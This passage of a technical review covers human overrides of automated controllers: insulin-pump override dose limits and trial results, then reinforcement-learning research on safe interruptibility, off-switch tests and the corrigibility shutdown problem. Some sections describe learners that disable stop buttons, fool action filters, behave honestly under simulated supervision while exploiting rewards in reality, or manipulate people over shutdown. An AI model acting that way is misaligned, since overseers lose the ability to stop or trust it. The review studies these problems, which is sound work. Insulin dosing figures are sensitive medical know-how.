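A patient who has not eaten has a glucose level of 150 mg/dL, and the floor is 70. One unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50. The pump normally delivers one unit an hour, which keeps glucose steady, and it can stop for three hours, so it can withhold 3 units. If the patient takes a dose of $D$ units and the pump withholds all it can, glucose eventually settles at $150-50(D-3)$. This stays at or above 70 if

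$$D\le\frac{150-70}{50}+3=1.6+3=4.6\ \text{units}.$$

The override limit here is 4.6 units. The first 1.6 units would lower glucose to the floor, and the pump can offset the other 3 by withholding insulin. The set of permitted overrides therefore depends on the patient's state. If one unit from an earlier bolus is still active, the limit falls to 3.6 units.

The true limit is lower, because the calculation compares totals and ignores timing. The patient's whole dose starts acting at once, while the pump withholds its 3 units gradually. Suppose the effect of every unit is spread evenly over six hours, as the formula of Sonzogni and colleagues implies. After six hours, a 4.6-unit dose has lowered glucose by the full 230 mg/dL. Withholding basal insulin has offset only 112.5 mg/dL of that drop, because the insulin withheld in the third hour would still have been acting. Glucose is then 32.5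 mg/dL, a severe low, and takes another three hours to climb back to 70.

The same calculation gives the largest dose that keeps glucose at or above 70 throughout:

| Assumption | Largest dose |
|---|---|
| Only the totals matter | 4.6 units |
| Insulin acts evenly over six hours | 3.85 units |
| The same, but the pump starts withholding an hour late | 3.35 units |
| Insulin acts evenly over three hours | 3.1 units |
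| The pump withholds nothing | 1.6 units |

The pump might react late if the patient injects insulin with a pen and does not record it, since the controller then has to infer the dose from falling glucose. In this example, faster insulin lowers the limit even though its effects end sooner, because the dose has acted before the pump has had time to withhold much insulin.

When a patient's override dose is above the limit, only carbohydrate can keep glucose from falling too low. The override's safety then depends on the patient also eating some, which the controller cannot do.

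A pump can avoid the problem if a filter has final control and can refuse or reduce the patient's dose. The iLet, another automated pump, does not let users give a manual dose, according to the position statement. Users instead report whether a meal is their usual size, larger or smaller, and the pump calculates how much insulin to deliver.

Patients can get around such a filter by giving it false information. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, an Italian expert statement from 2025, discusses SmartGuard, an algorithm that reduces a meal dose when it predicts low glucose. Users cannot switch off this reduction, which can leave glucose too high after meals, so the statement suggests entering 10–70% more carbohydrate than the patient plans to eat. This gives the patient back control over the dose, but any algorithm that uses the entry to predict glucose will plan for food the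 patient does not eat.

### Doses that are too large, late or missing

Buckingham and colleagues tested the Omnipod algorithm on deliberate dosing errors. Twelve adults spent 54 hours in a hotel under supervision and ate identical breakfasts on two days, once with the normal dose and once with 130% of it. The larger dose added 1.6 units on average. Over the next four hours, the algorithm delivered only 0.4 units less than after the normal dose, a difference that was not statistically significant.

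After the larger dose, two people's sensor readings fell below 70 mg/dL and three people ate extra carbohydrate. Neither happened after the normal dose. Average glucose was still 171 mg/dL after the larger dose, well above the controller's target of 120, which may explain why the algorithm held back so little insulin.

Buckingham and colleagues conclude that the algorithm was safe, but they tested it under mild conditions. They cite an earlier study in which 82% of adults with diabetes overestimated the carbohydrate in familiar foods, by 40% on average. The trial also excluded people who do not notice when their glucose is low and are the least likely to eat in time.

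The same trial included a dose that the controller could partly stop. With a high-fat dinner, participants took half of their bolus at once and spread the rest over four hours. The algorithm cancelled the remainder when it called for suspending insulin, which happened within an hour for seven of the twelve participants. Spreading out a dose gives the controller time to intervene before all the insulin is in the body.

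If the patient eats without taking a bolus, the controller detects the rise in glucose and delivers more insulin, so a full meal dose taken late can duplicate insulin that the pump has already given. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* warns that some dose calculators do not account for the automatic insulin, and advises patients to reduce a late dose or skip it.

The controller can handle a missed dose more easily, because it can add insulin. When participants in the hotel trial skipped their lunch dose, the algorithm delivered 6.6 units over four hours instead of 3.7. Glucose peaked at 243 mg/dL on average, compared with 180 after a normal dose, but nobody's glucose fell below 70.

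*Hybrid Closed Loop Overcomes the Impact of Missed or Suboptimal Meal Boluses* followed 60 children aged 6 to 12 in a longer trial. The share of days with at least one missed dose rose from 12% before automation to 22% after 72 weeks with it. Even so, with full-time automation, the children's glucose was in range about 64% of the time on days with one missed dose, compared with 54% before automation on days with none. The families may have relied on the pump to make up for missed doses, but without a control group, the analysis could not rule out a general decline in diligence.

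Frequent overrides are not necessarily harmful. In a retrospective analysis, *Bolusing frequency and amount impacts glucose control during hybrid closed‐loop* found that people with well-controlled diabetes gave themselves more boluses than others. More frequent boluses were associated with more time in range and had no detectable link to time below range.

### Time in range and low glucose in trials

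The main Omnipod 5 trial enrolled 240 people aged 6 to 70, who followed their usual treatment for two weeks and then used the system for three months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reports the results in the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*:

| | Usual treatment | Omnipod 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Children under 14: average time in range | 52.5% | 68.0% |
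| Aged 14 and over: average time in range | 64.7% | 73.9% |
| Children under 14: median time below 70 mg/dL | 1.38% | 1.48% |
| Aged 14 and over: median time below 70 mg/dL | 2.00% | 1.09% |

The children spent more time in range but had no reduction in low glucose. Three participants had a low so severe that they needed another person's help, and the investigators attributed none of these lows to the automated insulin. The trial had no control group, and the FDA considered it too small to compare rates of rare harms, so the agency planned to order a further study after the system went on sale.

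Randomised trials support the gain in time in range. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2026 review, includes a 13-week trial of Control-IQ, which also adjusts insulin according to predicted glucose. Among 102 children under six, time in range rose from 56.7% to 69.3% with the system and from 54.9% to 55.9% with standard care.

Evidence from type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin, also favours automated delivery. Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, pooled ten randomised trials with 786 people and found that time in range rose by 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, another 2026 review, describes a trial in which 26 adults on dialysis used a fully automated Cambridge system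 and their usual treatment for 20 days each, in random order. Time in range was 52.8% with the system and 37.7% without it, and median time below 70 mg/dL was 0.1% with the system and 0.2% without it. One person had a severe low during the automated period, while the algorithm was not running.

*Hypoglycaemia incidence and recovery during home use of hybrid closed‐loop insulin delivery* reports 377 episodes of low glucose with automation and 662 in the comparison periods among adults with type 1 diabetes. These totals do not show how the episodes were distributed across patients. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*, warn that group averages can hide low glucose in the most vulnerable virtual patients. Most of these trials also measure the patient and the pump together, and do not separate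 lows that followed an excessive bolus from other lows.

### When automatic mode stops

US rules require manufacturers to plan for the loss of automation. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Clinical Chemistry and Clinical Toxicology Devices* (2022) covers algorithms that calculate insulin doses and command a pump. Manufacturers must show that treatment remains safe when communication with the sensor or pump fails and when it returns. They must also show through testing that the system correctly handles and logs commands and faults during the interruption. They must train users and show in a study that users can operate the device safely. The rule does not specify a fallback dose. The FDA cleared a newer version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm under the same regulation in December 2025.

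The original Omnipod 5 switches to a limited mode after 20 minutes without sensor data. It then delivers no more than the preprogrammed basal dose until a valid reading arrives and automatic control resumes. The patient can also turn the algorithm off and use the pump manually. When the iLet loses sensor data, it instead lets users enter finger-prick meter readings for a limited time, according to Innolitics, a company that republishes FDA records.

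A fixed basal dose is a reasonable fallback for a patient whose glucose is steady, but not for one who has just taken a large bolus. If the pump in the dosing example loses its sensor and keeps delivering the full basal dose instead of withholding some of it, the largest bolus the patient can safely have taken drops to 1.6 units. A 3-unit bolus that was within the limit when the patient took it would then bring glucose to zero in the model unless the patient ate.

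## What reinforcement learners learn from being overridden

When a driver takes over from the platoon controller, or a patient adds a dose to the pump's plan, the override changes the state the controller plans from next, but not how it plans. A reinforcement learner revises its policy in response to what happens, so if people override it during training, it may behave differently later even when nobody intervenes. It may also learn to prevent people from intervening.

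### Reward, value and two ways to learn

After each action, a reinforcement learning agent receives a number, the *reward*. It tries to maximise its total reward, counting each reward less by a factor $\gamma$ for every step it has to wait. Many learners keep a *value function* $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the total that follows if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they adjust the estimate:

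$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[\,r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')\,\big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. Two classic algorithms differ only in $a'$. *Q-learning* uses the action with the highest estimated value in $s'$, while *Sarsa* uses the action the agent takes next. Under both, the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimated value, and sometimes a random one to explore.

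Suppose a human takes over in $s'$ and makes a worthless move. Sarsa includes the value of that move in its estimate for the action that led to $s'$, so that earlier action looks worse. Q-learning includes the value of the best action available in $s'$, even though the human did not take it, so the human's move does not affect its estimate.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so carrying a box earns only 0.5 on average. A robot that treats the shutdowns as part of its task has a reason to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

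### Treating the override as a change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to model an override as a temporary change in the agent's own policy, not as an event in its environment. Their model has three parts:

- The *initiation function* $I(s)$ determines whether an override should begin in state $s$, for instance because a human has pressed a button.
- The probability $\theta_t$ is the chance that the agent obeys at time $t$.
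- The *interruption policy* $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ determines what the agent does during the override, such as standing still.

If $\pi$ is the agent's own policy, it takes action $a$ with probability

$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid s)+\big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a\mid s).$$

The policy $\pi$ is *safely interruptible* if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is a sequence $\theta_t$ rising to 1 such that

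$$V^{*}(h_t)-V^{\pi}(h_t)\to 0$$

with probability 1. The history $h_t$ includes all the overrides so far. $V^{*}$ is the value of acting optimally from then on if no more overrides occur, and $V^{\pi}$ is the value of following $\pi$ under the same condition. In the limit, the agent must therefore choose as well as if nobody would ever override it again. A weaker version of the definition requires only that the average gap shrink to zero.

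A two-state example shows how Sarsa and Q-learning differ. In state 1, action $a$ earns 1 and leads to state 2, while action $b$ earns 0.9 and keeps the agent in state 1. In state 2, $a$ earns 1 again, but people override the agent with $b$, which earns nothing there. With $\gamma=0.5$ and no overrides, always taking $a$ is worth 2 and always taking $b$ is worth 1.8. If the agent obeys at least half of the overrides, taking $a$ in state 1 is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to take $b$ and avoid state 2. Q-learning values $a$ at 2 and $b$ at 1.9, however often the overrides occur, and keeps choosing $a$.

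Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. A small change to the update rule makes Sarsa safely interruptible. During an override, the update draws $a'$ from the agent's own policy instead of using the action the agent was forced to take.

The last theorem in "Safely Interruptible Agents" concerns an idealised planner that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. The planner takes the first model on a fixed list that fits its observations, acts optimally for that model, and sometimes explores at random. It is safely interruptible in the weaker sense, with small changes to its exploration. No computer could run this planner, but it is a counterexample to the argument that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its reward.

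### Why the agent must sometimes disobey

These theorems require the agent to ignore some overrides while it learns. Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. If a human always stops the robot at the door, the robot never learns what carrying boxes is worth.

Orseau and Armstrong give a schedule that leaves enough room for exploration. On the $n$th visit to a state, the agent explores with probability $\varepsilon$ and obeys with probability $\theta$, where

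$$\varepsilon=\frac{c}{\sqrt n},\qquad \theta=1-\frac{c'}{\sqrt n},$$

and $c$ and $c'$ are constants between 0 and 1. Even if the human tries to override the agent on every visit, the chance that it disobeys, explores and picks one particular action out of $m$ is at least $cc'/(mn)$. The sum of $1/n$ over all visits is infinite, so the agent tries every action infinitely often. If disobedience fell as $1/n$ instead, the chance would fall as $n^{-3/2}$. That sum is finite, so the agent might stop trying some action altogether.

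A second schedule depends only on time, with $\theta_t=1-c'/\log t$. If $c'=1$, the agent still ignores about 7% of override commands after a million steps and 5% after a billion. Because it decides afresh at every step, the chance that it stands still for ten steps in a row when a human needs it to is only 47% after a million steps. A smaller $c'$ makes the agent more obedient but slows its exploration. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether $\theta$ can rise faster.

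A designer can avoid this difficulty by adding the button after training ends, because the policy no longer changes then. The difficulty remains for an agent that keeps learning while it works.

### The chosen action and the executed action

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this analysis to other learners and other kinds of override. In a Markov decision process, the usual model of reinforcement learning, the action the agent chooses is always carried out. The paper's *modified-action Markov decision process* adds a function $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$, the probability that the machine carries out action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. This function can depend on the whole policy, so it can also represent a supervisor who tests the agent in a simulator before letting it act.

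Four propositions describe what different learners aim for in this model.

**Proposition 1** concerns methods, such as evolution strategies, that try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward. These methods look for the best policy given the overrides, so they exploit any way of avoiding an override that reduces reward.

**Proposition 2** concerns Q-learning, whose estimates settle where

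$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The function $P_A$ does not appear in this equation, so the solution and the learned policy are the same as in an environment without overrides.

**Proposition 3** concerns *Virtual Sarsa*, which draws $a'$ from the agent's own policy. $P_A$ is again absent, and the learned policy again ignores overrides.

**Proposition 4** concerns *Empirical Sarsa*, which uses the action the machine carried out:

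$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim P_A(\cdot\mid\pi,s')}\,Q(s',a').$$

For a fixed policy, these $Q$ values are the true values of the behaviour that results from the overrides. But the agent then picks the action with the highest $Q$ as if the machine were certain to carry it out, so it accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one. Sometimes no policy chooses only the actions that its own values rank highest. Langlois and Everitt construct a case in which an override occurs only if the agent is certain to choose a particular action. That action is therefore best only until the agent commits to it.

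Langlois and Everitt also prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa reach their solutions if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Empirical Sarsa does too, if a solution exists.

These results show that a learner's indifference to overrides depends on whether executed overrides enter its estimate of future value. Earlier work commonly explained the indifference by the difference between *off-policy* and *on-policy* learning. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about the best policy while following another, whereas Sarsa is on-policy and learns about the policy it follows. But Virtual Sarsa ignores overrides even though it is on-policy.

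An agent can avoid overrides by changing its surroundings, for instance by disabling a switch, or by changing its policy so that the supervisor has no reason to step in. Empirical Sarsa gives the agent an incentive only to change its surroundings, while direct reward maximisation gives it an incentive to do both. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter on its actions.

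### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of whether an agent learns to disable an override. The agent moves through a grid of cells to a goal worth 50 points and loses one point per step. The direct route passes through a corridor where, half the time, an override holds the agent in place until the episode ends after 100 steps. A longer route takes it over a button that disables the override. Pressing the button earns more reward on average, but a safely interruptible agent should not press it.

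Leike and colleagues trained two neural-network learners, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the overrides, while A2C learned to press the button. A2C is a *policy-gradient* method, which adjusts the policy directly to make actions followed by high rewards more likely.

Rainbow behaved this way only after a change to its code. During an override, the agent proposes a move left, but the environment substitutes a move up, which leaves the agent where it is. The update has to credit the result to the move up. If it credits the move left, the agent learns that moving left often fails in the corridor, and the override again becomes part of the task.

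This detail may explain an experiment that seems to contradict the theorems. Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, trained an ordinary Q-learner that earned 10 points for each step in a goal cell and lost one point for each step elsewhere. A simulated human occasionally pressed a button and steered the agent away from the goal by remote control. When these overrides happened during training, the agent learned to disable the button before going to the goal. It earned 9,945 points per trial, close to the 9,967 possible without overrides. When the overrides began only after training, it did not disable the button and earned 5,655. The agent probably learned to disable the button because it attributed the remote-controlled moves to its own actions or to the environment.

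Riedl and Harrison's remedy is to switch the agent's sensors and controls to a simulation during the override, so that it keeps collecting reward. When the human returns control, a copy of the agent that does not learn drives the real machine to the goal before the original resumes. With this method, the agent left the button alone and earned 9,967 points, despite spending 263 steps away from the goal. Without the copy, the agent disabled the button every time in one variant of the grid. Riedl and Harrison have no proof that the full method always works, and a street would be much harder to simulate convincingly than a grid.

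### Learners that ignore supervision, and learners that deceive it

Langlois and Everitt ran four learners on their own version of the off-switch test and on two other tasks. In one of those two, which Leike and colleagues had also devised, the agent can drink whisky on its way to a pot of gold. The whisky earns a small reward, but afterwards random moves replace most of the agent's chosen ones.

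In the other task, a supervisor checks the agent in simulation. The agent chooses whether to work in a simulator or in reality, and gets its choice 90% of the time. In either place it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in the simulator and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. If the agent is in reality, the supervisor first runs its policy in the simulator. If the agent exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

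| Learner | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Prefers to work in | In the simulator | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Simulator | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

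The average rewards follow from the rules of the supervision task. An agent that always prefers reality and works honestly would earn 1.8 in this task. For each learner, all 100 training runs on the task produced the same policy.

The evolution strategy earned the most reward by behaving well in the simulator and exploiting the flaw in reality. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earned the least, because the supervisor kept catching them. Langlois and Everitt consider these two arguably the safest, since their failures make the faulty reward obvious.

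The first two tests show a drawback of ignoring overrides. No learner both left the switch alone and avoided the whisky, because in both tests something other than the agent's policy determines its later actions. A designer can get both results by recording the effects of whisky as part of the environment and human overrides as changes to the agent's actions. This requires someone to decide in advance which interventions the agent should learn from.

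### When other agents learn from the override

An agent can also learn from overrides of its neighbours. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Both cars earn reward for speed, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, and Adam becomes too afraid to override his own car even though he still can.

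With several learners, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, so the original definition no longer works. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that agents keep exploring and that overrides not affect how an agent updates its values after a given state and action.

Q-learners meet this condition if each one observes what all the others did, because it can then distinguish Adam's braking from the effects of its own actions. Learners that see only their own actions do not meet it. In the proof, two agents each choose between two actions and earn 1 point if their choices match. Overrides push agent A toward action 0 and agent B toward action 1, which B already prefers. When A takes action 0, it earns the point with probability $\varepsilon(1-\theta)/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is B's exploration rate and $\theta$ is the probability that B obeys an override. If $\varepsilon=0.1$,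 that is 5% without overrides and 0.5% if B obeys 90% of them. What A learns about action 0 therefore depends on how often people override B.

El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this by telling every agent when any agent has been overridden and discarding those steps from the training data. Discarding data can distort what an agent learns. If the data included no steps that lead to a certain state, the agent would treat that state as unreachable. Their method avoids this distortion because an override depends on the situation before the action, not on the action's result.

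However, it can waste almost all the data. If people tried to override all five cars in a platoon at every step, and each car ignored 7% of the attempts, only about two steps in a million would be free of overrides. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect real operators to intervene far less often.

### What safe interruptibility leaves out

Overrides are guaranteed not to change the policy that a Q-learning agent eventually learns. This guarantee applies to a finite set of states, with a separate table entry for each action in each state. It holds only in the limit, so it does not bound how the agent behaves after, say, a million steps. Rainbow's result suggests that the effect can carry over to neural networks, but the guarantee does not cover them. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a network may overfit to the states that overrides push the agent into.

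The guarantee also doesn't require the human to respect any constraint. The definition allows every interruption policy, including one that drives the car into the barrier. This is reasonable for a theorem about incentives, because the agent's estimates of its own actions don't depend on how good the human's actions are. But a safety proof concerns the states the machine actually passes through, so it needs a permitted override set.

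The theorems for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no crash is permanent and the agent can try everything infinitely often. A simulator can satisfy this assumption by restarting after a crash, but a safe set is needed because a real agent cannot recover from some states.

An agent whose learning ignores overrides also fails to prepare for them. Suppose a Q-learner drives the car toward the barrier at 20 m/s and earns reward for speed. In the limit, it brakes as late as it can, 33.3 m before the barrier, even if people often override it during training by accelerating for two seconds. It would need 102.3 m to survive the worst such override. Empirical Sarsa could learn to leave more room if crashes reduced its reward enough, but it would also learn, through the same update, to disable the override. The next section describes planners that prepare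 for an override without resisting it.

Finally, these results assume that the agent sees the full state. A policy that relies on memory must also handle what an override leaves in that memory. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) addresses this problem for drones.

### Learning inside a safety filter

Designers of safety filters treat overrides in the opposite way. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) makes the filter part of the environment and lets the agent adapt to it. The paper's *perfect* filter changes an action only if that action might take the machine out of the largest possible safe set.

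The theorem has three parts. First, the machine never leaves the safe set during training, whatever actions the learner proposes. Second, a learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges with the filter. Third, the best policy it can learn, run through the same filter, gets as much reward as the best safe policy. The first part holds only if every action the filter substitutes satisfies the constraints.

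Oh and colleagues tested two approximate safety filters on a simulated wheeled robot. The first allowed an action only if a simulated fallback could then bring the robot to a safe state, such as a standstill. With this filter, there were no safety violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The second used a neural network's estimate of safety and had some violations, though fewer than unfiltered learners. Filtered learners' final rewards matched or exceeded those of unfiltered learners.

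This guarantee conflicts with the schedule that Orseau and Armstrong use. A safety filter has to work from the first step, so $\theta=1$ throughout and the agent never experiences the unsafe actions, but Q-learning's theorem requires it to try them infinitely often. Oh and colleagues avoid the conflict because their learner only needs to find the best safe behaviour, and the filter stays in place after training.

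If somebody removes the filter, nothing ensures that the policy is safe. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the action the filter carries out when the agent proposes $a$. The reward and the next state depend only on $\phi(s,a)$, so

$$Q(s,a)=Q\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big).$$

A learner in the filtered car therefore has no reason to brake rather than press the accelerator and let the filter brake. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained this way may rely on the filter. It also recommends updating the value function with the executed action, which Rainbow also needed in the gridworld.

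In practice, learners often need fewer corrections as training continues, perhaps because the action the filter substitutes usually earns less reward than the best safe action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), the filter made large corrections to a drifting car early in training and much smaller ones later. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) reports that policies learn to avoid unnecessary overrides and calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment.

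In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a simulated four-legged robot with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, and add a penalty that teaches the policy to need fewer corrections. When they disturbed the robot or changed the terrain, it fell less often than with ordinary PPO. The filter that corrects the policy's actions relies on a learned prediction of whether the robot will stay upright, so it has no proof of safety.

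Less is known about how policy-gradient learners respond to overrides in general. Langlois and Everitt tried REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, on a task with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, where the environment favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. The evolution strategy learned to prefer the worst action and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning always chose the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE behaved like neither, splitting its choices between the two better actions and earning −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left an explanation to future work.

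### Teaching an agent to avoid being stopped

Some designers train agents to avoid human intervention, because a person who stops a robot shows that it was doing something wrong. The simplest version gives the agent a reward of −1 whenever someone stops it and 0 otherwise. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows that this reward can leave the task badly underspecified. In one simulation, a supervisor stopped a lunar lander if it descended too fast near the ground, and the lander learned to avoid the ground altogether.

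Their alternative starts from a policy that already performs the task imperfectly and penalises the agent for departing from that policy. With this method, the lander learned to land without being stopped. The method also worked when supervisors reacted late or made mistakes, but all the supervisors were simulated.

Neither version distinguishes avoiding the behaviour that alarms the supervisor from disabling the stop button. If the agent could reach the button, disabling it would earn a perfect score under the simple reward. Starting from a policy that rarely touches the button would make this less likely but not rule it out.

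## Agents designed to accept shutdown and to make it harmless

A planner can have a reason to disable its stop button even if it was never overridden in training. If its model predicts that a human may stop it and that it will achieve less as a result, the plan with the highest expected value may be one that prevents the human from stopping it.

Suppose a delivery robot can take three routes to the same address. Route A crosses a busy road, and route B follows a pavement. Route C runs through a tunnel with no radio signal, so the operator cannot stop the robot there. Each route's payoff is the trip's value to the robot's owner, in points.

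| Route | Payoff if the robot finishes | Payoff if it stops on the way | Chance that the operator stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, across the road | 10 | −20 | 30% |
| B, along the pavement | 8 | 6 | 30% |
| C, through the tunnel | 9 | −5 | 0% |

A planner that doesn't account for overrides takes A for its payoff of 10, although the true average on that route is only $0.7\times10+0.3\times(-20)=1$. A planner that predicts overrides scores A at 1, B at 7.4 and C at 9, so it takes C, the tunnel. It does this because the tunnel has the highest average payoff, not because it has an instinct for survival. But nobody can stop the robot on that route, even for a fault that the payoffs leave out.

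### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call this the *shutdown problem*. Their agent maximises a function $U_N$, which is its programmers' imperfect first attempt to specify their goals, and it has a shutdown button. They look for a new function $U$ that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
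3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents, or new versions of itself, only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises $U_N$.

Giving an agent a fixed reward for shutting down can lead it to prevent or cause its own shutdown. Suppose finishing its task is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance that someone presses the shutdown button. If shutting down earns 4 points, the agent expects 7, so it does better by giving up 1 point to disable the button and ending up with 9. If shutting down earns 16, the agent expects 13 but can get 16 by making sure that someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might do harm on purpose to get its programmers to stop it. Only a reward close to 10 removes both incentives, and the right reward changes whenever the score the agent expects from continuing does.

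In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose agents that have their own shutdown as their final goal and do useful work as a means to it. They argue that such agents need not manipulate people into stopping them.

*Utility indifference*, a technique from Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors of *Corrigibility*, instead adjusts the reward automatically. Let $a_1$ be the agent's action before anyone can press the button, and let $U_S$ be a function that rewards proper shutdown. Then

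$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button,}\\ U_S+f(a_1) & \text{if somebody does,}\end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1)=\mathbb E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1]-\mathbb E[U_S\mid\text{press};a_1].$$

The term $f$ compensates the agent for whatever it loses by stopping. On route A the compensation is 30 points, so the robot expects 10 points whether or not the operator intervenes. On route B the compensation is 2 points, and the robot expects 8. The tunnel is still worth 9. The robot therefore has no reason to hide in the tunnel, but it takes route A, where a stop leaves it in the middle of a busy road.

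Soares and colleagues prove that this always happens. Until someone presses the button, the agent acts exactly like a $U_N$-maximiser that is certain nobody will press it, so it gives up nothing to prepare for shutdown. In their example, an agent writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent will not do the little extra work needed to make the machines halt safely when someone presses the button, however much damage they might cause, because the compensation would make up for the damage. The Q-learner in the barrier car, whose learning ignores overrides, fails to prepare in the same way.

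The compensation also creates an incentive to "manage the news". Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. If the agent only watches the toss, it gets 5 points on average. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so $\mathbb E[U_N\mid\text{no press}]$ rises to 10, and the compensation gives the agent 10 points after tails as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, which violates the third requirement.

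### Treating the instruction as set from outside

The agent gains from the arm because its planner treats an unpressed button as evidence about the coin. A planner could instead calculate what would happen if something outside the situation fixed the button's position. In that calculation, the coin still lands heads half the time whatever the button's position, so the agent gains nothing from the arm.

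*Causal indifference* calculates payoffs this way. Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, describes it with an imaginary three-sided die. On one very unlikely result, a hidden mechanism blocks the button. On another, equally unlikely, the mechanism presses it. The objective counts only these two cases, in which pushing or guarding the button makes no difference. Apart from a constant factor, the agent maximises

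$$q\,\mathbb E[U_N\mid \mathrm{do}(\text{no press})]+(1-q)\,\mathbb E[U_S\mid \mathrm{do}(\text{press})].$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$ means that something outside the situation sets the button, and $q$ is a weight that the designer fixes in advance. With $q=0.7$, a stop has a weight of 0.3 on every route, including the tunnel:

| Route | Score if the planner ignores overrides | Score if it predicts them | Score with a fixed weight of 0.3 |
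|---|---|---|---|
| A | **10** | 1 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 7.4 | **7.4** |
| C | 9 | **9** | 4.8 |

The planner with the fixed weight takes the pavement. It gets no reward for being out of the operator's reach, and it prefers a route where a stop does little damage.

Causal indifference is much like contingency MPC, with shutdown as the emergency. But it trades off the normal case against the emergency, so the robot's choice of route depends on the weight given to shutdown. The robot takes the road if the weight is below 1/16, the tunnel if it is between 1/16 and 1/12, and the pavement if it is above 1/12. A hard constraint, like the one that keeps a car ready for an operator's override, doesn't depend on the weight. If the planner had to reject every route on which a stop is worth less than zero, only the pavement would remain.

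A fixed weight also gives the robot no reason to stay in contact. If the tunnel had a lay-by and stopping there were worth 7 points, the tunnel route would score 8.4 and the robot would choose it. It would be ready to stop in the tunnel, but no stop instruction could reach it there.

Taylor points out two further problems, both because the objective ignores nearly everything that is likely to happen. One is that the agent makes bad bets, because it treats the button press as unrelated to what the operator intends. With the weights above, it would accept a bet that gains 1 point if the button stays up and loses 2 if it is pressed, even as the operator reaches for the button.

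The other problem is that the agent plans for a world in which people press the button and the button fails. People would then try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs (Taylor's example), so the agent has a reason to prevent this, for instance by manipulating them psychologically. Taylor doubts that telling people not to use other means is realistic.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

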